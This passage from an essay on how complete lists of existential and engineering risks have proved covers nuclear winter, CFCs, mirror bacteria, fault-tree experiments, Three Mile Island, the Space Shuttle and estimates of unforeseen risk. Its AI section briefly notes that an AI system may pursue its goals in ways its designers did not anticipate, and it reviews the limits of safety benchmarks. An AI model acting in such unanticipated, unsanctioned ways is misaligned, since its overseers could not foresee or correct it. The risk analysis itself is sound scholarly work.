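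The journal *Ambio* asked the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write about the effects of nuclear war on the atmosphere, and he began by updating earlier work on ozone. While doing this, he and John Birks realised that burning forests, cities and oil fields would fill the air with dark smoke. In *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon* (1982), they estimated that the smoke could block at least half of the noon sunlight over much of the Northern Hemisphere.

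Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan had studied how dust cools a planet's surface, drawing on observations of a dust storm that covered Mars in 1971 and on the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. In 1983 they added smoke to their model and found that a 5,000-megaton nuclear war could lower temperatures in continental interiors to between −15°C and −25°C.

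Military planners knew that cities would burn in a nuclear war. But the sociologist Lynn Eden, in *Whole World on Fire* (2004), describes how American planners left fire out of their damage estimates for decades because they thought it too unpredictable to calculate. Meanwhile, the scientists who understood how airborne particles affect sunlight were studying Mars. By the time anyone considered how smoke from burning cities would affect sunlight, the danger had existed for about thirty years, and the world's arsenals were approaching their peak of about 70,000 warheads.

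Scientists still disagree about how bad a nuclear winter would be. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a better climate model and found much milder cooling. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues, using a more modern model, found that a war between the United States and Russia could cool the world by 7–8°C on average. A group at Los Alamos led by Jon Reisner concluded in 2018 that a war between India and Pakistan would send far less soot into the upper atmosphere than Robock's group had assumed. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. Forty years of research has not refuted the mechanism, but none of these studies shows that a nuclear winter would kill everyone.

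### CFCs and the ozone layer

In 1930, the year of Ord's imaginary survey, the chemist Thomas Midgley inhaled a new refrigerant in front of the American Chemical Society and blew out a candle with it to show that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable. The gas was a chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC, and it replaced refrigerants that had killed people when they leaked. If a panel of scientists had been asked that year about threats to humanity, they might well have named CFCs as an example of progress.

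CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which makes them safe to handle but also lets them build up in the air. James Lovelock measured one of them across the Atlantic in the early 1970s, and in 1973 he and his co-authors wrote in *Nature* that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the gases go. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms, and each atom then attacks ozone in two steps:

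Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle thousands of times. By then, industry was making about 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year.

Molina and Rowland were right about the danger, but for several years forecasts of the damage shrank. Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 16% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% in a decade. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low readings, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors. The forecasting models had left out the reactions on polar cloud surfaces that turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone.

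Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. A United Nations assessment in 2022 expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world that had never regulated the chemicals and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065.

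Bostrom used thinning of the ozone layer as his example of a global risk that is endurable, and so far he has been right. But Crutzen argued in his 1995 Nobel lecture that if the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a catastrophic ozone hole would have opened everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the problem. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone almost a hundred times as effectively as chlorine. Crutzen noted that nobody had thought about the atmospheric effects of releasing chlorine or bromine before 1974, and concluded that humanity had been "extremely lucky".

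Crutzen's remark is about a history that did not happen, and it is easy to make too much of it. Industry had a reason to choose chlorine, because bromine is scarcer and more expensive. Even a worldwide ozone hole might have been endurable, since governments could have banned the compounds once they understood the cause. But nobody chose chlorine to protect the ozone layer. The case is good evidence that industry can mass-produce a dangerous substance for decades before the danger is listed, and that the severity of the danger can depend on a choice made for unrelated reasons.

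### Mirror bacteria

The newest danger in the table is mirror bacteria, which people described before anyone could create them. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and cannot flip every molecule at once, but a laboratory might eventually assemble one.

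*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024), a paper in *Science* by 38 researchers, warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, the researchers argued, so they might barely respond to reversed ones. In experiments, mirror proteins resist the cutting that immune cells rely on to identify an invader, and do not reliably cause the body to make antibodies. The immune system clears the ordinary bacteria that regularly enter through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, but mirror bacteria might stay and multiply.

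Outdoors, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would be poor at using most natural sugars and amino acids, which have the wrong handedness for them. But common species such as *E. coli* can grow on widely available nutrients that have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues therefore could not rule out a mirror bacterium that spreads through many ecosystems and fatally infects a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

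The researchers also doubted that safeguards would hold. Engineers could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but the bacteria might evolve out of the dependence, or somebody could remove it on purpose. Antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could apply them to whole ecosystems. The researchers recommended that funders refuse to support attempts to create mirror bacteria, but said that work on individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs, should continue.

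The basic worry had by then been on record for 32 years, though it wasn't on anyone's list of dangers in a useful sense. Smith's *Opening remarks* (2025) to a workshop on the subject quoted a 1992 letter to *Science*, which said that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack by normal life, and that anyone planning to synthesise it should first consider such matters in detail. An article in *WIRED* made a similar point in 2010. Yet according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), nobody assessed the risk thoroughly until building mirror life began to look possible. Some of the 38 researchers had themselves hoped to create mirror bacteria in the long term, and most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

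Other experts have since accepted the concern but are less sure of the details. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) records a discussion that the UK government's chief scientific adviser chaired in January 2025. The participants observed that reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but might also stop it from causing disease in the usual ways, and that nobody knows which effect would dominate. They thought some existing antibiotics would work, and that mirror organisms were at least decades away. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the workshop where Smith spoke. One participant there said that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking, and others asked whether mirror organisms could survive in nature.

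Official concern about mirror life grew quickly in 2026. *Mirror Life*, a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board that BBC Science Focus dates to March, called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and noted that laboratories had already made enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. In June the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall concluded that creating mirror organisms failed their test for acceptable research. Wain-Hobson complains in *More tedium to call out* that the two have long defended experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. In July the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for the riskiest work in biology, and Clemson University reports that the policy's definition explicitly includes creating mirror organisms.

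This agreement is less independent than the number of bodies suggests. WHO largely restates the 2024 analysis, and the National Academies held their workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit with eleven advisers who co-wrote the *Science* paper. It is also unclear how near the danger is. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the *Science* paper's authors do not believe anyone is now pursuing mirror bacteria, while Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, say that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Both may be true, since a laboratory can state a goal before it starts work on it. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, gives the common estimate that the danger is 10 to 30 years away.

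Mirror bacteria deserve a separate entry if an entry has to be specific enough to build safeguards against. They could be classed as engineered pandemics, which earlier lists already included, but the usual defences against pandemics fit them badly. The participants in the British discussion noted that current monitoring could not detect mirror life, because it recognises only natural molecules, and a vaccine for people would not protect wheat.

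The case partly supports both of the first two views. A serious new candidate appeared in 2024, as people who think the list is open-ended would expect, but the proposed remedy is a targeted ban on building mirror organisms. Kalra and colleagues argue that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They expect few reliable warning signs, so they see little use in waiting and adapting, and they treat resilience as a limited fallback.

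### Alarms that faded

Besides missing some dangers, people have overestimated others. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb feared that it would ignite the atmosphere and, according to Wiblin and colleagues, that it might also set off the hydrogen in sea water and burn away the oceans. Many atomic scientists suspected that the reassuring calculations left something out, and the president apparently never heard about the possibility. Bostrom says such an outcome was physically impossible, but he still counts the first test as an existential risk because nobody at the time could be sure.

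People had some grounds to doubt the calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15. The calculation about the atmosphere was right, but before the tests nobody could have known for certain that it didn't contain a similar mistake.

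Worry about self-replicating nanotechnology faded for a different reason. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described microscopic machines that could consume the biosphere by using living things as raw material to copy themselves. In 2002 Bostrom ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among his sudden disasters, above nuclear war, and an accidental release sixth. He thought a destructive machine would be considerably easier to build than a defence against it. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. The same year, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that useful nanoscale factories would not need free-living replicators, so engineers could avoid an accidental release. Nobody refuted the possibility of deliberate misuse, but researchers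 mostly stopped worrying because nobody was getting closer to building the machines.

Fears of overpopulation faded because population growth slowed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to past population figures and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, according to Timelines Wiki. The growth rate began to fall within a decade, and the world now has a little over eight billion people.

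Not every alarm that faded was mistaken. Igniting the atmosphere was never possible, but ozone loss is a smaller worry today because governments banned the chemicals that cause it. The ozone forecasts also show the danger of dismissing a risk too early. A reviewer in 1984 would have seen three successive estimates, each lower than the last, and might reasonably have judged ozone loss a false alarm a year before the report from Halley Bay.

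### Whether later discoveries are more dangerous

Dickens sees a pattern in Ord's estimates. Natural dangers, which have always been present, look least likely to destroy humanity, those that emerged in the twentieth century look more likely, and those that depend on future technology look most likely. If the pattern continues, people will discover still worse dangers as technology advances. Dickens thinks a simple extrapolation from history gives little reason for optimism, though protective inventions might outpace dangerous ones. He puts no more than 50% confidence in the argument.

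A plausible reason for this pattern is that technology keeps increasing the harm people can do and reducing the number of people needed to do it. Mirror bacteria, the latest addition to the table, fit this explanation well. Kalra and colleagues think the bacteria might cause far more damage than past pandemics and wars.

Dickens also considers a less alarming explanation, that all existential risks may be unlikely and the recent ones look worse only because people understand them poorly and start from too high a guess. Ord made a related point to Wiblin and colleagues, that an asteroid impact sounds like a very plausible way for humanity to end until one considers how long people have survived. New technologies have no comparable record, so the first guess tends to stand. The philosopher William MacAskill similarly argues for starting from a low rate of catastrophe and requiring strong evidence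 before treating the present as exceptional.

Dickens does not find this persuasive, because most of human history is a poor guide to a civilisation with today's technology, and because some dangers have come visibly close. The United States and the Soviet Union nearly started a nuclear war more than once. In October 1960, American radar in Greenland reported dozens of incoming missiles. Officers at the command centre in Colorado were alarmed until they remembered that the Soviet leader was visiting New York, and investigators later found that the radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. Such incidents are evidence that the estimate for nuclear war is based on more than a bad first guess, but they don't support the estimates for AI or engineered pathogens, which are the highest. Dickens adds that if poor understanding inflates estimates, people should worry less about known risks too,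 so the argument gives no reason to prioritise known risks over unknown ones.

The record of faded alarms can't by itself show that early estimates of risk were too high. Suppose researchers know little about a new danger, and think there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 1 in 10 and a 90% chance that it is 1 in a million. Their best estimate is then about 1 in 100. If further research settled ten such cases, nine estimates would typically fall to almost nothing and one would rise tenfold. Most of the alarms would look foolish afterwards, even though the estimates had been right on average. To show that early estimates are too high, someone would have to show that the increases don't balance the decreases. For existential risks, the record can't include the worst cases, because nobody would survive to record them.

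A stronger objection is that Dickens's pattern would appear even if new dangers were no worse than old ones, because researchers have had decades to discard the early fears that came to nothing but have not yet had time to do the same with recent ones. Bostrom's 2002 ranking provides a rough test. It fits the pattern, with nanotechnology at the top and asteroids near the bottom, but nanotechnology has since dropped off the standard lists.

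The pattern also rests on very little data. Natural dangers rank low mainly because the argument from long survival applies only to them, so the gap between natural and human-made dangers isn't evidence of a trend over time. The only other support is that one philosopher rates two future technologies above nuclear war and environmental damage. Even if that rating is sound, it is a weak basis for predicting the next technology.

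### Whether new entries are slowing

Ord suggested to Wiblin and colleagues that somebody should plot the dates on which people discovered existential risks, to see whether new ones are running out. The eight dangers in the table, not counting the false alarm, allow a crude version of that plot. With global warming dated to the 1980s and mirror bacteria to 2024, people recognised four of them in the 48 years up to the end of 1977 and four since, so the pace looks steady. If nuclear winter is counted as part of nuclear war, and mirror bacteria as a kind of engineered pathogen, only two have been recognised since 1977, which looks like a slowdown.

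The second count is still no evidence that the rate of discovery has changed. If discoveries came at random at a constant average rate, six of them would split between two equal periods at least as unevenly as four and two about 69% of the time. Even the first count leaves the present rate very uncertain. At the usual 95% confidence level, four discoveries in 48 years are compatible with an average of anywhere from one every 5 years to one every 44.

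Counts of the dangers that arose in recent decades are also bound to be too low, because dangers take time to recognise. CFCs were in use for 44 years before Molina and Rowland explained the danger. If the danger of a chemical introduced in 1990 took as long to recognise, nobody would know about it until 2034. Torres also raises the possibility that human minds cannot grasp some dangers, which would then never appear in any count.

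Hardly anyone looked for existential risks as a group before the 1990s, but several research institutes do now. If many more researchers were together finding new dangers no faster than before, that would be some evidence that fewer important ones are left to find. Nobody has measured the search effort well enough to make this comparison. Even a reliable count would not account for how likely each danger is, and a single late discovery could add more risk than all the earlier ones combined.

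## How complete expert lists of failures have proved in engineering

Engineers write down what might fail in cars, reactors and spacecraft, and later find out what does. They can therefore check their lists against actual failures, which nobody can do with a list of existential risks. The comparison can show that engineers left a danger off the list, or that they listed it but rated it too low.

### A fault tree with missing branches

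A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down, level by level, into possible causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories introduced the method, according to the University of Idaho's *Fault trees*. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978) used a tree for "a car fails to start" to test how much people notice when a tree leaves something out.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the design. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. One group saw the full tree. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches missing. In the instructions, the researchers warned every group that the categories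 probably didn't cover all possibilities.

If people had noticed the missing branches, they would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The researchers took that share from the answers of the group that saw the full tree. They later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group and missing branches | People who saw the cut tree | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the cut tree | What "other" should have been |
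|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students moved only about a sixth of the missing share into "other". They gave most of the rest to the battery and the fuel system, which were still listed. The second group moved a little over a quarter, and the mechanics about 40%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as lay people, which seems harsh because they did more than twice as well as the students who saw the same tree. But the mechanics still moved less than half of the missing share, and there were only 29 of them across two groups.

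A second study found the same effect. It also found that people who saw a fault tree with branches removed gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start, from all causes combined, than people who saw the full tree. So an incomplete list may lead people to underestimate the total danger as well as the part the list omits.

Fischhoff and his co-authors attributed the result to availability, the tendency to judge things as likely when they come easily to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others. One was that people might trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The other was that people might file a missing cause under a remaining branch, since a loose wire could count as a battery fault or an ignition fault, which would make a small "other" category partly reasonable. The researchers varied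 the credibility of the tree's supposed source, and separately observed which causes people could think of and how they sorted them. Availability held up as a broad problem, ambiguous categories added to it, and credibility explained none of the effect.

Fox and Clemen (2005) offer a more serious rival explanation in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. They suggest that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. In the car experiment, an equal share for "other" is one-seventh with the full tree and one-quarter with a cut tree, an increase by a factor of 1.75. The first group of students raised "other" by a factor of 1.8, almost exactly the predicted increase. The second group raised it by a factor of 2.9 and the mechanics by 3.6, so equal shares can't fully explain the results.

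If Fox and Clemen are even partly right, an estimate of unlisted danger depends on how someone divides the list. A person who splits engineered pandemics into ten entries may lower their estimate for "something unforeseen" without having learned anything. Fox and Clemen found less of this bias among people who knew the subject better, but they still found it among leading experts in decision analysis. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern for fault trees with branches removed, where more knowledgeable people came closer to the right answer but still fell short of it.

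### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers calculate the chance of an accident from the chances of the smaller failures that would produce it, usually without guessing the share of each branch as the students did. They begin with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and estimate how often it happens. They then draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail, until every path ends in either safety or damage. For each safety system, they draw a fault tree that traces its failure back to failures of individual parts and human errors, whose rates they have or can estimate.

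The arithmetic is simple when failures are independent. If two parts fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, a system that needs both parts fails with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and a system that needs only one fails with probability p₁p₂. The frequency of an accident sequence is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probability of each failure that follows, and the total risk is the sum of these frequencies over all sequences.

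Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and either of two pumps could then cool the reactor. If each pump fails independently one time in 100, both fail one time in 10,000, and the reactor loses its cooling once in 10 million years. But if the analysts have overlooked a shared weakness that disables both pumps one time in 1,000, the reactor loses its cooling about once in 900,000 years, eleven times as often as they calculated. They listed the failure of both pumps but underrated it because they missed one of its causes. The same error can therefore count as a missing danger or an underrated one, depending on how detailed the list is.

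A shared weakness of this kind appeared in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. Slovic and colleagues give other examples of experts who understood the parts of a system but missed a connection between them. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. Planners who built dams and levees did not anticipate that people would feel safe and build on the flood plain. Floods became rarer, but the average yearly damage rose.

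Analysts also tend to be too sure of the numbers they put on the failures they list. When people give a range they think is 98% likely to contain some quantity, the true value falls outside it 20–50% of the time. In one test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. Seven independent, well-judged ranges would all miss only once in 128 trials, although engineers who learned the same methods may well make the same errors.

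### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also called WASH-1400, was the first full assessment of this kind for nuclear power. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a team that examined two American plants, one of each main type, and applied the results to the whole industry. The team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, but the team concluded that small leaks, ordinary disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk.

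In 1978 a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It approved of the method and wanted regulators to use it more, but had little confidence in the numbers. Slovic and colleagues quote its conclusion that "we are certain that the error bands are understated", though it could not say by how much. It blamed thin data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty. It also could not tell whether the estimates themselves were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

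The accident at Three Mile Island began ten weeks later, on 28 March, when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the instruments seemed to show that the reactor held too much water, so the operators cut the flow to a trickle. Coolant escaped through the valve for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

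Rasmussen's team had listed every mechanical step in this sequence: the loss of feedwater, the relief valve that fails to close, and the small leak that results. It had estimated that the smallest class of leak would occur about once per 1,000 reactor-years. American plants had by then operated for a little over 400 reactor-years, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded from the study's figures that people should have expected something like it in that time. But the study put the frequency of a core melt at one per 20,000 reactor-years, which made the chance of a melt within 400 reactor-years about 2%.

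Much of the gap between those two figures comes from what the operators did. The team had included human mistakes, such as leaving a valve closed after maintenance or failing to act in time, but had largely left out the possibility that operators would misread the situation and turn down equipment that was working properly. The team had listed the stuck valve, but its rating fitted this plant badly because a different company had designed the reactor, and its relief valve opened more readily than those the team had studied.

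An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had noticed the missing entry before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators cut the emergency flow before they found the leak, as those at Three Mile Island later did. The engineer warned in writing that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. The accident is therefore weak evidence that the danger was impossible to foresee, and better evidence that a danger can stay off the official list after an expert has described it.

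The analysts had also overestimated some dangers. The damaged reactor released far less radioactive iodine than assessments of the time assumed for a melted core, because most of the iodine stayed in water and inside the building. If regulators had multiplied every estimate by ten to be safe, they would have made this one less accurate.

The Three Mile Island accident did more to promote probabilistic assessment than to discredit it. The nuclear industry began to use the method for safety only after the accident, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). The accident also led engineers to monitor critical safety functions.

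Later experience suggests that the original frequency was too low for the world's reactors. By 2011 power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and the largest accidents had destroyed or badly damaged five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one core per 2,900 reactor-years, or one accident per 4,800 if Fukushima counts as one. The comparison is rough because Rasmussen's team did not claim to describe Soviet or Japanese plants. The three Fukushima cores melted after one tsunami flooded the site's backup power, which is the same kind of shared failure as the fire at Browns Ferry.

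### The Space Shuttle

NASA adopted probabilistic assessment later than the nuclear industry. After an early calculation gave the Apollo programme a discouragingly low chance of success, the agency turned to qualitative methods. Its main one, failure modes and effects analysis, lists each part, how it could fail and what would follow. The method is good for finding possible failures but ranks them poorly, because it doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely each one is. NASA's handbook says that the agency recognised the importance of quantitative methods only after it lost the Shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986.

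By then people inside NASA disagreed about the danger. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

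Feynman also reported an estimate that used no fault tree. A range safety officer had counted the failures of earlier solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. Allowing for the mistakes of early designs, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket, and that special care might bring it a little below 1 in 100. Such an estimate includes causes that nobody has listed, because they produced some of the failures counted. Dam builders had a similar record. According to Slovic and colleagues, about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure for a new dam.

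In 2011, as the programme ended, Teri Hamlin and colleagues at NASA used 30 years of flight experience to reconstruct the risk at each stage. They put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at roughly 1 in 10 on the earliest flights and about 1 in 90 on the last. Even the pessimistic engineers had therefore underestimated the risk by a factor of about 10, and the managers by a factor of about 10,000. The risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, then came down in steps, mainly after the losses of *Challenger* and *Columbia* had made the worst weaknesses obvious.

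The reconstruction is a model, and its builders knew which parts had failed, so it could exaggerate the early danger. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, NASA would have had only a 7% chance of completing 25 flights without a loss, and about a 27% chance of losing no more than one vehicle. It lost one, on the twenty-fifth flight. That record is compatible with the reconstruction but can't confirm it, and it is almost impossible to reconcile with a risk of 1 in 100,000.

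NASA already knew of the dangers behind the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*. On *Challenger*, hot gas escaped past a rubber seal in a booster rocket joint. The agency already listed that joint among the items whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching in the cold. In 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its return because a piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Foam had come off on most earlier flights, and managers treated it as a maintenance problem. They did not appreciate that such light material could break a hole in the wing's leading edge. In both cases, people mainly underrated a listed danger, although the way the foam did its damage was at least partly missing from the list.

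NASA now calls the difference between calculated and actual risk "unknown and underappreciated" risk. Unknown risks come from accident scenarios that analysts have not identified, and underappreciated risks come from identified scenarios whose likelihood or harm they have underestimated. In a 2016 paper, Allan Benjamin, Homayoon Dezfuli and Chris Everett compared early risk estimates with later experience in spaceflight, nuclear power and aviation, and proposed adding a margin to the calculated risk. The margin should be largest for new and complex systems developed under pressure, and can shrink as operating experience reveals what the analysts got wrong.

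A combined margin makes sense for someone who must decide whether to launch, because the crew is in equal danger whether the risk comes from named or unnamed dangers. But it doesn't show coverage, the share of the total risk that comes from named dangers. Suppose analysts put the risk from named dangers at 0.8% and from everything else at 0.2%, and the true total turns out to be 8.2%. If they had only underrated the named dangers, coverage is 98% and targeted safeguards deserve far more money. If the whole error lay in the unnamed dangers, coverage is 10% and most of that money would go to the wrong dangers. The Shuttle figures show how large the total error can be, but only investigations of particular accidents show whether it lay in the named or the unnamed dangers.

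### Dangers that have never occurred

The investigations give some support to the view that broad categories cover most of the danger. Analysts had listed the loss of coolant and the failure of a booster seal. They did much worse at judging how likely these failures were, how failures would combine, and what people would do during an accident. If the same is true of existential risks, the familiar categories may be roughly right while the probabilities and mechanisms attached to them are badly wrong.

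There are strong reasons to be cautious about that inference. A reactor's valves open and close often enough for engineers to count their failures, and the Shuttle's boosters had thousands of predecessors, but there is no comparable record for civilisation. Engineers who assess a plant also know roughly what will be in it next year, while nobody knows this about civilisation over the coming century.

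The car experiment also applies only in part to existential risks. The students and mechanics surely knew that cars have ignition systems, but didn't think of them while looking at a diagram that left them out. Someone reading a list of existential risks could similarly forget a danger they have heard of. The experiment didn't test how people estimate dangers that nobody has conceived of, and there is no complete fault tree of existential risks to check such estimates against. Still, it gives some reason to expect that people looking at a familiar list will allow too little for everything missing from it.

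Wisakanto and colleagues have tried to adapt probabilistic assessment to AI, where most of the outcomes they worry about have never happened. They explain why the engineering method does not transfer directly. Analysts can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but they can't divide a modern AI system that way. An AI system may also change when its developers retrain it, and it may find ways to reach its goals that its designers did not anticipate. A fault tree for such a system could therefore become incomplete after the analysts have finished it, even if they made no mistakes.

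Under this method, assessors look for harms that a conventional list would omit by working through the system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from these to possible harms and place each harm in a broad band of probability, often a factor of ten wide, with their reasoning written down. The bands are a sensible response to the false precision that the Lewis committee criticised in the Reactor Safety Study, but a band can still be in the wrong place, as the NASA managers' estimate was by four factors of ten. The final report card adds up only the risks that somebody assessed. Assessors have to choose a buffer to cover the rest, and they have no past failures from which to work out how large it should be.

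The tests that AI developers run mostly check for dangers people already understand. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing AI systems. It classed 170 as tests of known and well-understood risks, such as harmful answers to fixed prompts. Another 33 looked for new examples of risks that people anticipate but do not fully understand, and 5 covered problems documented elsewhere in machine learning that safety testers usually overlook. Only 2 could reveal wholly unforeseen behaviour. One had language models write large numbers of new tests, and the other let several AI systems interact. A low number is partly to be expected, since a fixed test must specify in advance what counts as failure. But the two exceptions suggest that a more open search can find some risks missing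 from the list before they cause harm.

The benchmarks are also weak at rating the dangers they include. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of them relied mainly on the proportion of tests passed or failed, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. They propose multiplying the rate at which a system complies with a kind of harmful request by how common such requests are in real use. One older model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful content, but after this correction, the estimated exposure to hateful content was about six times as high as for self-harm. The method requires records of real use, so it can improve the ratings of everyday harms but not of a catastrophe that has no record.

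Yu and colleagues also recommend that designers state which risks their benchmark leaves out, which only 72 of the 210 benchmarks do. In the car experiment, the students read a general warning that the list was incomplete before they answered, but it helped them little. People gave the ignition system appropriate weight when it was listed. Naming the omitted kinds of risk will therefore probably do more good than adding a line about unknown dangers.

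## How much of the risk lies outside the list

Assessors need some idea of q, the probability of an existential catastrophe from something nobody has listed, to set a buffer for unlisted dangers. Governments need it to divide their budgets between targeted safeguards and general capacity. Hardly anyone has tried to estimate it. Thomas Rowe and Simon Beard surveyed estimates of existential risk in 2018 and found only one source that considered unknown risks, according to *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*. Ord published a second estimate in 2020.

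### Two published estimates

The earlier figure comes from *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a 2015 Global Challenges Foundation report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. They gave "unknown consequences" a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord gave unforeseen human-made dangers a 1 in 30 (3.3%) chance. The table compares these with the figures for named dangers, as Dickens collected them.

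| Danger | Ord (2020) | Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 0.0001% | 0.00013% |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.01% | 0.00003% |
| Stellar explosions | 0.0000001% | Left out |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | No figure |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Engineered pandemics or synthetic biology | 3.3% | 0.01% |
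| AI | 10% | 0–10% |
| Nanotechnology | Under "other" | 0.01% |
| Dystopia or bad global governance | Under "other" | No figure |
| Global system collapse | No row | No figure |
| Other human-made dangers | 2% | No row |
| Unforeseen or unknown | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| **Sum** | 18.99% | 0.13% with AI at 0, 10.13% with AI at 10% |
| **Unforeseen share of the sum** | 17.6% | 77% or 1% |

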